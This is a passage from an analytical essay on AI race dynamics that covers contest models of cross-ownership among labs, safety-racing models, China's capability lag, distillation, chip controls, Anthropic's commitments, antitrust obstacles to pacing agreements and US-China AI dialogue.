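In the simple contest, a lab that spends slightly less than its rival has only a slightly smaller chance of winning. In AI, spending slightly less might reduce a lab's chance by more. *Silent Interests and All-Pay Auctions* (Konrad, 2005) studies a contest in which every firm pays its bid and the highest bidder takes the whole prize. One firm may own part of a rival without any say over it, a form of cross-ownership like Google's stake in Anthropic.

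Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the strongest firm, 95 to the next and 80 to the third. Without any shareholdings, the two strongest firms compete and the third doesn't bid, because it would lose money by competing. The strongest firm's expected profit is 5, the difference between its value and its closest rival's.

Now suppose the strongest firm owns 40% of the second. If the strongest firm stops bidding, the second has only the third to beat and can expect a profit of 95 − 80 = 15. The strongest firm's share of that is 6, more than the 5 it could earn by bidding, so it drops out and the third firm starts to bid. On Konrad's formulas, total spending falls from about 93 to about 74, while the third firm's chance of winning rises from zero to 42%. As in the contest with a high-cost outsider, restraint slows the race and lets a new firm compete.

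The effect would be rarer with a smaller stake. If Google and Anthropic both valued the prize at 100 and Google held its 13.7% of Anthropic, Google would drop out and leave Anthropic to compete with the third firm only if that firm valued the prize at more than about 93, almost as much as Google does.

Very small stakes can make the race faster, even between the firms that share profits. If the strongest firm in the example owned 5% of the second instead of 40%, total spending would rise from about 93 to 95. The stake reduces what the strongest firm gains by winning. This makes the two firms more evenly matched, so the second firm has a better chance of winning and bids more. Fu and Lu (2013), in *Competitive effect of cross-shareholdings in all-pay auctions with complete information*, likewise find that two unequal bidders who own shares in each other can spend more than they would without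 those shares.

### An outsider that learns from the leaders

Askell and colleagues list free-riding on the front-runner's research as one advantage of arriving late. An outside lab can study published papers, hire researchers, or train its models on the leaders' outputs. Suppose each dollar that A and B spend gives C 25 cents' worth of progress. That spillover would lead A and B to spend less even without shared owners, because part of every dollar helps a competitor.

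The effect of the leaders slowing down depends on whether C can also do its own research. If it can, it replaces some of the progress it can no longer copy. At a weight of 0.16, its own spending rises from about $1.28 billion to $1.44 billion, and its chance rises from 38% to 42%. Copying gives C a better starting position, but the leaders' restraint helps it by about the same amount as before.

If C can only copy A and B, it slows down whenever they do. Its chance stays at 20% whatever they spend, so they no longer need to hurry because of C, and the slowdown is the full 16%. A real outsider is probably somewhere between these two cases, and may move away from pure copying as its own research improves.

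If every lab could copy every other, the race would slow more than it does under shared ownership. In Gan's model, if all labs immediately publish every finding about how to make models more capable, no lab can get ahead, and they all slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Gan admits that in practice labs publish late and leave things out. The model also doesn't include foreign rivals, who could read everything the labs published and keep their own findings secret.

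### Several labs making money at once

Customers may keep buying from several AI companies, as they do from several cloud companies. The market in the merger example would then describe AI better than a contest for a single prize. If A and B put a weight of 0.16 on each other, C's share of sales rises from 33% to 37%, the same increase as in its chance of winning the contest, because the formula is the same. Total output falls by only 2.5%, about half as much as total effort fell in the contest. A and B lose $10 out of $1,800, while C earns $138 more.

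If C served only customers whom A and B could not reach, such as firms in a country that bans their products, it would have little reason to respond to either lab. A and B could then slow down as if C did not exist. An outsider gains more from their restraint when its market overlaps more with theirs.

Softer competition after a launch can also make the race to launch more intense. If B is willing to delay its product because its owners also own A, then A will have the market to itself for longer by launching first. The same is true for B if A is willing to delay, so both have more reason to hurry. C could disrupt this by entering the market sooner than either expected.

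### Spending the lead on safety

If A and B used the extra time to make their models safer, a slower race could be worthwhile even with a stronger C. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how safe a leader can be and still win. In its model, each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of building AI without a disaster. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first.

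Armstrong and colleagues also give the teams a level of enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When every team knows the others' skill, the leader's safety equals its skill lead over the second team divided by the enmity, capped at 1.

To see why, suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and chooses a safety level s. The second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − 0.2, which would also be its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − enmity). It therefore stays behind as long as s is no more than 0.2 ÷ enmity. With an enmity of 1, the highest safety level at which the leader stays ahead is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

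Common ownership reduces enmity. If B puts a weight of λ on A's profit, A's success is worth λ to B, so the enmity between them is 1 − λ. With λ at 0.16, the safety level A can sustain rises from 0.2 to 0.2 ÷ 0.84, or about 0.24. With λ at 0.5, it would rise to 0.4.

But A also has to stay ahead of C. Suppose C is 0.3 behind and has an enmity of 1. However friendly A and B become, A cannot choose a safety level above 0.3 without giving C a reason to overtake it. If C is as close behind as B, shared ownership of A and B does not improve safety. And if A and B do less research because they no longer fear each other, C may catch up, which lowers the limit on A's safety level. Common ownership improves safety most when the commonly owned labs are close to each other and everyone else is far behind.

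Having fewer teams usually also lowers the chance of disaster. If no team knows its own skill or its rivals', enmity is at its highest, and skill and safety are equally important, the chance of disaster is 67% with three teams and 50% with two. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when teams know only their own skill. If skill matters much more than cutting corners, only unskilled teams take big risks, and adding teams makes an unskilled one less likely to win. With an enmity of 0.5 and skill four times as important as safety, the chance of disaster is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two.

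In Gan's model, catastrophe is also less likely with fewer labs. With two labs instead of three, each puts 11% of its computing into research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe is 53% instead of 75%. Gan also tests requiring every lab to raise the share of its computing used for safety from 5% to 25%. The labs then race harder, putting all the remaining 75% into research. The risk still falls, but only to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also set their pace.

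A leader may be able to pause while a follower catches up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time while safety research advances steadily. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible once the most advanced model gets ahead of safety research. In the paper's "pacing strategy", the leader goes some distance beyond the safe level, then stops until safety research or the follower catches up. The follower races the whole time, which adds no risk until it overtakes the leader, because the risk depends only on the most advanced model.

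Whether firms benefit from slowing down depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose two evenly matched firms could increase their profits by 10% a year by racing, and safety research advances 40% as fast as they can. Keeping pace with safety research ("pacing") would give them 4% growth, so both would be better off racing if the yearly risk of disaster were below about 6%. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing can last when the risk is low and only pacing when it is high. In between, either can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Shared owners might help two firms settle on pacing in that middle range, but a third firm that expected everyone to race could still overtake them.

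The two models also differ on the effect of secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams generally take more risks when they know how skilled their rivals are, because close competitors then cut corners to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a firm can build up a lead before the other notices. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep responding to each other. Labs release new models every few months and watch each other closely, so the second model is probably more realistic. Even if shared owners passed information between A and B, the two labs would still not learn from them what C was doing.

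The effect of a stronger outsider also depends on how careful it is. Suppose A or B would cause a disaster 10% of the time after winning, and C 40% of the time. In the simple contest with no shared owners, the overall risk is 20%. At a weight of 0.16, C wins more often, so A and B would have to reduce their own risk from 10% to about 8.4% to keep the overall risk at 20%. At a weight of 1, C wins half the time and contributes the whole 20%, so the overall risk would be no lower than before even if A and B's models were perfectly safe. If C were as careful as A and B, its better chance of winning would not raise the overall risk, and any extra care A and B took would lower it.

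## Would Chinese developers overtake a slower Western frontier?

In the contest model, the outside lab starts level with its commonly owned rivals. But Chinese developers start several months behind American ones, so they would not immediately overtake a slower Western frontier. Whether they eventually did would depend on the size of the gap and how much of their progress comes from following the leaders.

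### How far behind they are

Researchers usually give the gap as a lag, the time between a Chinese model's release and that of the first American model that did equally well. Some compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which are available only through the developer or its partners. This is close to comparing China with the United States because Chinese companies make the strongest open models, although Alibaba also keeps some of its models closed.

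Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one Capabilities Index. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has concentrated on hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack a simulated company network, where a complete break-in takes 32 steps. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models on software, science, mathematics and hacking, most recently in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). For the autumn, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has a hacking comparison, and the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* has a looser estimate.

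| Measured by | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average since 2023 | Best Chinese and best American models, all skills | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all skills | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open and best closed models since January, all skills | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.2, all skills | About 6 months |
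| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Chinese models in general | Up to 9 months |

The gap in hacking narrowed in the first half of 2026, from the 6 to 10 months that AISI had measured through most of 2025. But AISI warned that open models might not soon match the big jumps that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. The next strong Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, did not match them. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models.

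Comparisons of test scores can give a very different impression. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported in early October that the best Chinese model trailed by only 3% on the public test LiveBench, scoring 81.1 to 83.4. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware reported scores on another index of 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one. American labs had released stronger models in between, and the index had added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

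Easy tests also hide gaps. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on school mathematics problems and Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On a software test that CAISI had never published, so developers could not train for it, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. According to *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though private testers sometimes run Chinese models through outside hosts that may make them perform worse. Six to nine months seems the best estimate of the gap for late 2026.

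### Why the lag does not show who would lead

As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the usual figure for China's lag is backward-looking. It measures how long ago an American lab had a model as good as a Chinese lab's current one. The time the Chinese lab would need to reach today's best American model has to be forecast, because it depends on future chips, staff and help from AI.

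The two figures can differ a lot because models improve in jumps. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, its score of 51 matched one that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached only 3.4 months earlier, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). But Anthropic had already released a model that scored 60 on the same index.

Epoch AI's figures show the same thing. The four-month lag it measured came with an average gap of 8 points. Between the start of December 2025 and 20 April 2026, the best open Chinese score rose from 146.5 (DeepSeek-V3.2) to 151.6 (Kimi K2.6), or about 1.1 points a month. At that rate, closing an 8-point gap would take about seven months, even if American labs released nothing in the meantime. The scores are uncertain, and Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159.

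This forecast assumes that the Chinese labs could keep up their speed with nobody new to follow.

### Following is cheaper than leading

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) that the best model in the world will always have cheap imitators, because training a model that matches it six months later costs a fraction of what the leader paid. Their example is DeepSeek's V3, which followed OpenAI's GPT-4o. They say imitation is cheaper because each further gain in ability multiplies the computing power needed, and because better methods keep lowering the cost of reaching any given level.

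Suppose each step up in AI capability costs four times as much as the last, and better methods halve the cost of every step within six months. A leader pays $100 million for a step. A follower takes the same step six months later for $50 million, while the leader's next step costs $200 million. The follower can stay one step behind indefinitely on a quarter of the leader's budget, but to overtake the leader it has to spend the $200 million.

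Knowing that something works also helps followers catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months despite limited public information. Several labs also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, some using several times less computing. Epoch doubts that these spillovers are enough to close the whole gap.

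The most disputed shortcut is distillation, in which a lab trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting another 28.8 million in about six weeks, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress.

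*China's AI runs on American chips*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the highest estimate of how much distillation matters. It reports that Chinese models are about six and a half months behind, but that on computing power alone they should be about 13 months behind. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) strongly disagrees, arguing that a stronger model's answers give a new model a useful start in learning to reason, but that Chinese labs would not slow down much without them.

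The accusations come from a company that loses customers to cheap copies, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved any model. Copying also happens in the other direction. The American company Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model partly on data from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

### Chips and money

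Distillation still needs chips, and Chinese labs get most of theirs from the United States. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some legally, smuggle others, and rent the largest share in foreign data centres. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending that much training data over the internet could have taken months. Still, the US has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China.

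The US Commerce Department has recently tightened its rules on renting to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Zhipu has delayed releases for lack of chips, and that data centers in the region now have idle machines. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, but Huawei has trouble getting enough fast memory for them.

Chinese developers are also short of money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. CAISI puts Zhipu's 2025 revenue at $105 million, enough to pay for about two days of Anthropic's computing at its rate of spending in the first half of 2026. A Bloomberg Intelligence analyst thinks the Chinese industry could remain unprofitable until 2030 because of its price war, The Business Times reports.

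### What a Western slowdown would change

If Western labs stopped improving their models, Chinese labs could gain from distillation and from reproducing Western breakthroughs only until they caught up, because they would then have nothing new to copy. Methods in general would also improve more slowly, because Western labs contribute much of that progress.

Chinese labs would continue their own research, and Huawei would keep working on chips. Western labs would need fewer chips, but that would help Chinese labs only if Washington let them use the spare ones. The idle machines in Asia suggest that export rules limit Chinese labs more than Western demand does.

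A rough formula shows how much this matters. Let r be the share of their present speed that Chinese labs would keep if Western progress stopped completely, and d the fraction by which Western progress slows. Chinese progress then slows by (1 − r) × d, so the gap shrinks by r × d months every month, and the time to catch up is

lead ÷ (r × d)

The table uses a seven-month lead. Its first two slowdowns are the spending cuts that the two commonly owned labs made in the contest model.

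| Western slowdown | Chinese labs keep all their speed (r = 1) | Chinese labs keep half (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (profit weight of 0.16) | 5.8 years | 11.7 years |
| 44% (profit weight of 1) | 16 months | 32 months |
| A complete stop | 7 months | 14 months |

If the Western frontier stood still, Chinese developers would probably overtake it within about a year. But common ownership seems able to slow it only slightly, so overtaking it would take many years. With the founders' real voting power, the profit weights were below 0.01 and the slowdown was less than 1%, so Chinese developers would need decades to close the gap.

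Nobody knows r. Beren's view implies a value near 1. Based on computing power alone, the gap would be 13 months, which suggests that Chinese labs relying on their own resources would need up to 13 months to reach today's frontier. That points to a lower r, since the table gives about 13 months for r = 0.5.

The formula also assumes steady progress. If AI systems begin to do most AI research, a lab that is six months ahead when that happens might pull away quickly, and a small delay beforehand could make it lose the lead. But research by AI systems takes a lot of computing power, which China lacks.

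Common owners might also slow releases without slowing training. Chinese labs would then have less to learn from while the unreleased Western models kept improving, so the gap between the best Western and Chinese models could widen even as the gap between released models shrank.

### The argument that restraint only helps China

Dario Amodei gave a careful version of this argument in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". As quoted in Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, after which projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. David Sacks, formerly the White House adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". The argument needs four premises:

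1. Chinese developers are close enough to pass a slower West.
2. They would not slow down too.
3. They are after the same thing as the American labs.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers of going fast.

The formula supports the claim that Chinese developers are close enough to overtake the West, but only for a large slowdown. Amodei's limit is exact if r is 1. If Chinese labs depend partly on Western ones, the West could delay for longer than its lead without being overtaken.

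Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, objects that nobody says how large a lead would be enough. Officials and experts she asked in Washington had no clear answer, and she takes the implicit one to be "the larger, the better". She thinks Americans keep feeling threatened because they mistake China's resources for capabilities:

- China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't replace missing chips.
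- Famous researchers have gone home to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much.
- China collects a lot of data, but Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and labs now get most of their gains from specialised training data, which Chinese companies still buy.

Those are good reasons to doubt that China would suddenly surge, but weaker reasons to doubt that it would keep up its ordinary pace. The argument that it would overtake a slower Western frontier requires only the ordinary pace. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) concluded after Kimi K3's release that China can close a new gap quickly even if American labs pull ahead again. 80,000 Hours adds that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China and that more of them now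 stay there.

80,000 Hours also doubts that some advocates of racing believe their own argument. Sacks pushed for looser limits on Nvidia's sales abroad, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warns that China is "nanoseconds behind" while asking to sell it more chips. People who feared losing the race would presumably want to restrict those sales. Their motives don't make the argument wrong, though, and Amodei, who also makes it, wants tighter controls. He thinks a larger lead gives democracies room to slow down. Qian worries that "get ahead first" then becomes a permanent reason not to slow down.

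Whether a Chinese lead would be worse than a faster race depends partly on how much Western progress speeds up Chinese progress. If Chinese labs reproduce each American advance about half a year later and publish it for anyone to download, then dangerous capabilities developed by American labs soon become available without their safeguards. In the government tests, neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 refused to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. By the same reasoning, a slower frontier would delay those copies. That delay will not reassure people who think the greatest danger is an authoritarian government with the strongest AI, and measuring lags cannot settle that disagreement.

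### Are Chinese developers running the same race?

Some Chinese companies say they are trying to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that DeepSeek's goal was AGI, and in early 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI his company's main goal.

China's government has emphasized using AI more than building the most powerful system. In 2017 it aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for adoption, such as getting AI agents and smart devices into more than 70% of their intended uses by 2027. It also wants independence from American suppliers. When Washington approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip in January 2026, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it in order to protect the Chinese chip industry. A government that put reaching AGI first above all its other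 goals would probably have let them buy the chips.

That weakens the idea that Beijing would put all its resources into overtaking a paused West. Chinese labs might not pause, though, since companies that sell AI to factories and phone users still want to improve their models. Beijing could also change its mind if it saw a chance to take the lead.

### Western rivals would get there first

Other American labs would overtake one that slowed on its own long before a Chinese lab caught up. On Epoch AI's index in late April 2026, OpenAI's best publicly released model scored 158.2 (159.4 for the more expensive Pro version), followed by Google's at 156.6, Anthropic's at 156.2, Meta's at 155.1 and Moonshot's at 151.6. The top American score had taken about eight and a half months to rise 8 points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. At that rate, the four American companies were within about three months of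 each other, and Moonshot was about seven months behind OpenAI. In late November, Tom's Hardware still placed OpenAI, Google and Meta between Anthropic, which had the top score, and the best Chinese lab.

Even if shared owners got Microsoft to slow down, they could not outvote the people who control the other American labs. In practice, those labs are beyond the shared owners' control, as Chinese labs are, and they are closer to the frontier than DeepSeek or Moonshot.

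### What the labs have promised

Anthropic has made several statements about slowing down that are hard to reconcile. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it will hold back a model. The earlier version promised a pause if safeguards were inadequate, but under the new one Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the labs, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment, but neither company promised to slow down alone. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. He also finds that the company's core plan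 is to have AI systems improve their successors, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

At the listing in November, Amodei said that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". According to Hindustan Times, he added that the company would not bend to business or political pressure.

Suppose a new Claude model fails its safety tests while OpenAI is two months behind. Under its promise at the listing, Anthropic would wait, even if OpenAI overtook it. Its February policy would let it continue, because two months is hardly a significant lead. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's plays down how much the company would sacrifice for safety. No court could enforce the promise at the listing, and Anthropic can change its policy again, as it did in February.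 It would probably delay a single model for some weeks or months, but it would probably not stay behind its rivals for long unless they slowed too.

### Agreements between labs

If no lab will slow down alone, the labs could agree to slow down together. Such an agreement would bind the founders who set the pace, even though shared owners can't influence them, but American antitrust law makes it risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output, whatever the reasons for them, and weigh the benefits and harms of most other kinds. A pact to train smaller models or release them later could look much like an agreement to limit output.

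Safety is a poor defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 a professional society of engineers defended its ban on members bidding against each other on price by telling the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful.

Companies have also got into trouble for agreeing to hold back technology. The US Justice Department sued American carmakers in 1969, alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers held back technology that would have protected the public, whereas AI labs would say they were holding back something dangerous. An American court might still reject that defence, because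 in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a public safety argument for an agreement among engineers not to compete on price.

Other forms of cooperation are legally safer. Fudan University cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about Chinese distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they helped to found. Labs can also develop common safety tests, ask the Justice Department for its view before they act, and lobby Congress together for a law that slows all of them. Alternatively, Congress could exempt a pacing agreement from the Sherman Act. A mandatory slowdown would cover Meta and SpaceX as well as the labs that want to slow down, but not Chinese developers unless Beijing imposed similar rules.

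### Agreements between states

ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) noted in mid-September that the US and Chinese governments both say they are worried about AI's risks. On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November.

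An incident channel could help the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit anyone's training. A limit on training would require each side to check what the other's labs were doing, which is harder than monitoring American companies that have already agreed to admit evaluators.

Since the summit, the two governments have mostly moved apart on AI. Both have taken steps to tighten the rules on foreign investment in Chinese developers, and Washington has closed off more of the chip rentals that Chinese labs rely on. By Amodei's reasoning, the chip limits give American labs more room to slow down because they lengthen the American lead. But they may also convince Beijing that Washington wants only China to slow down, which would make a joint slowdown harder to agree on.
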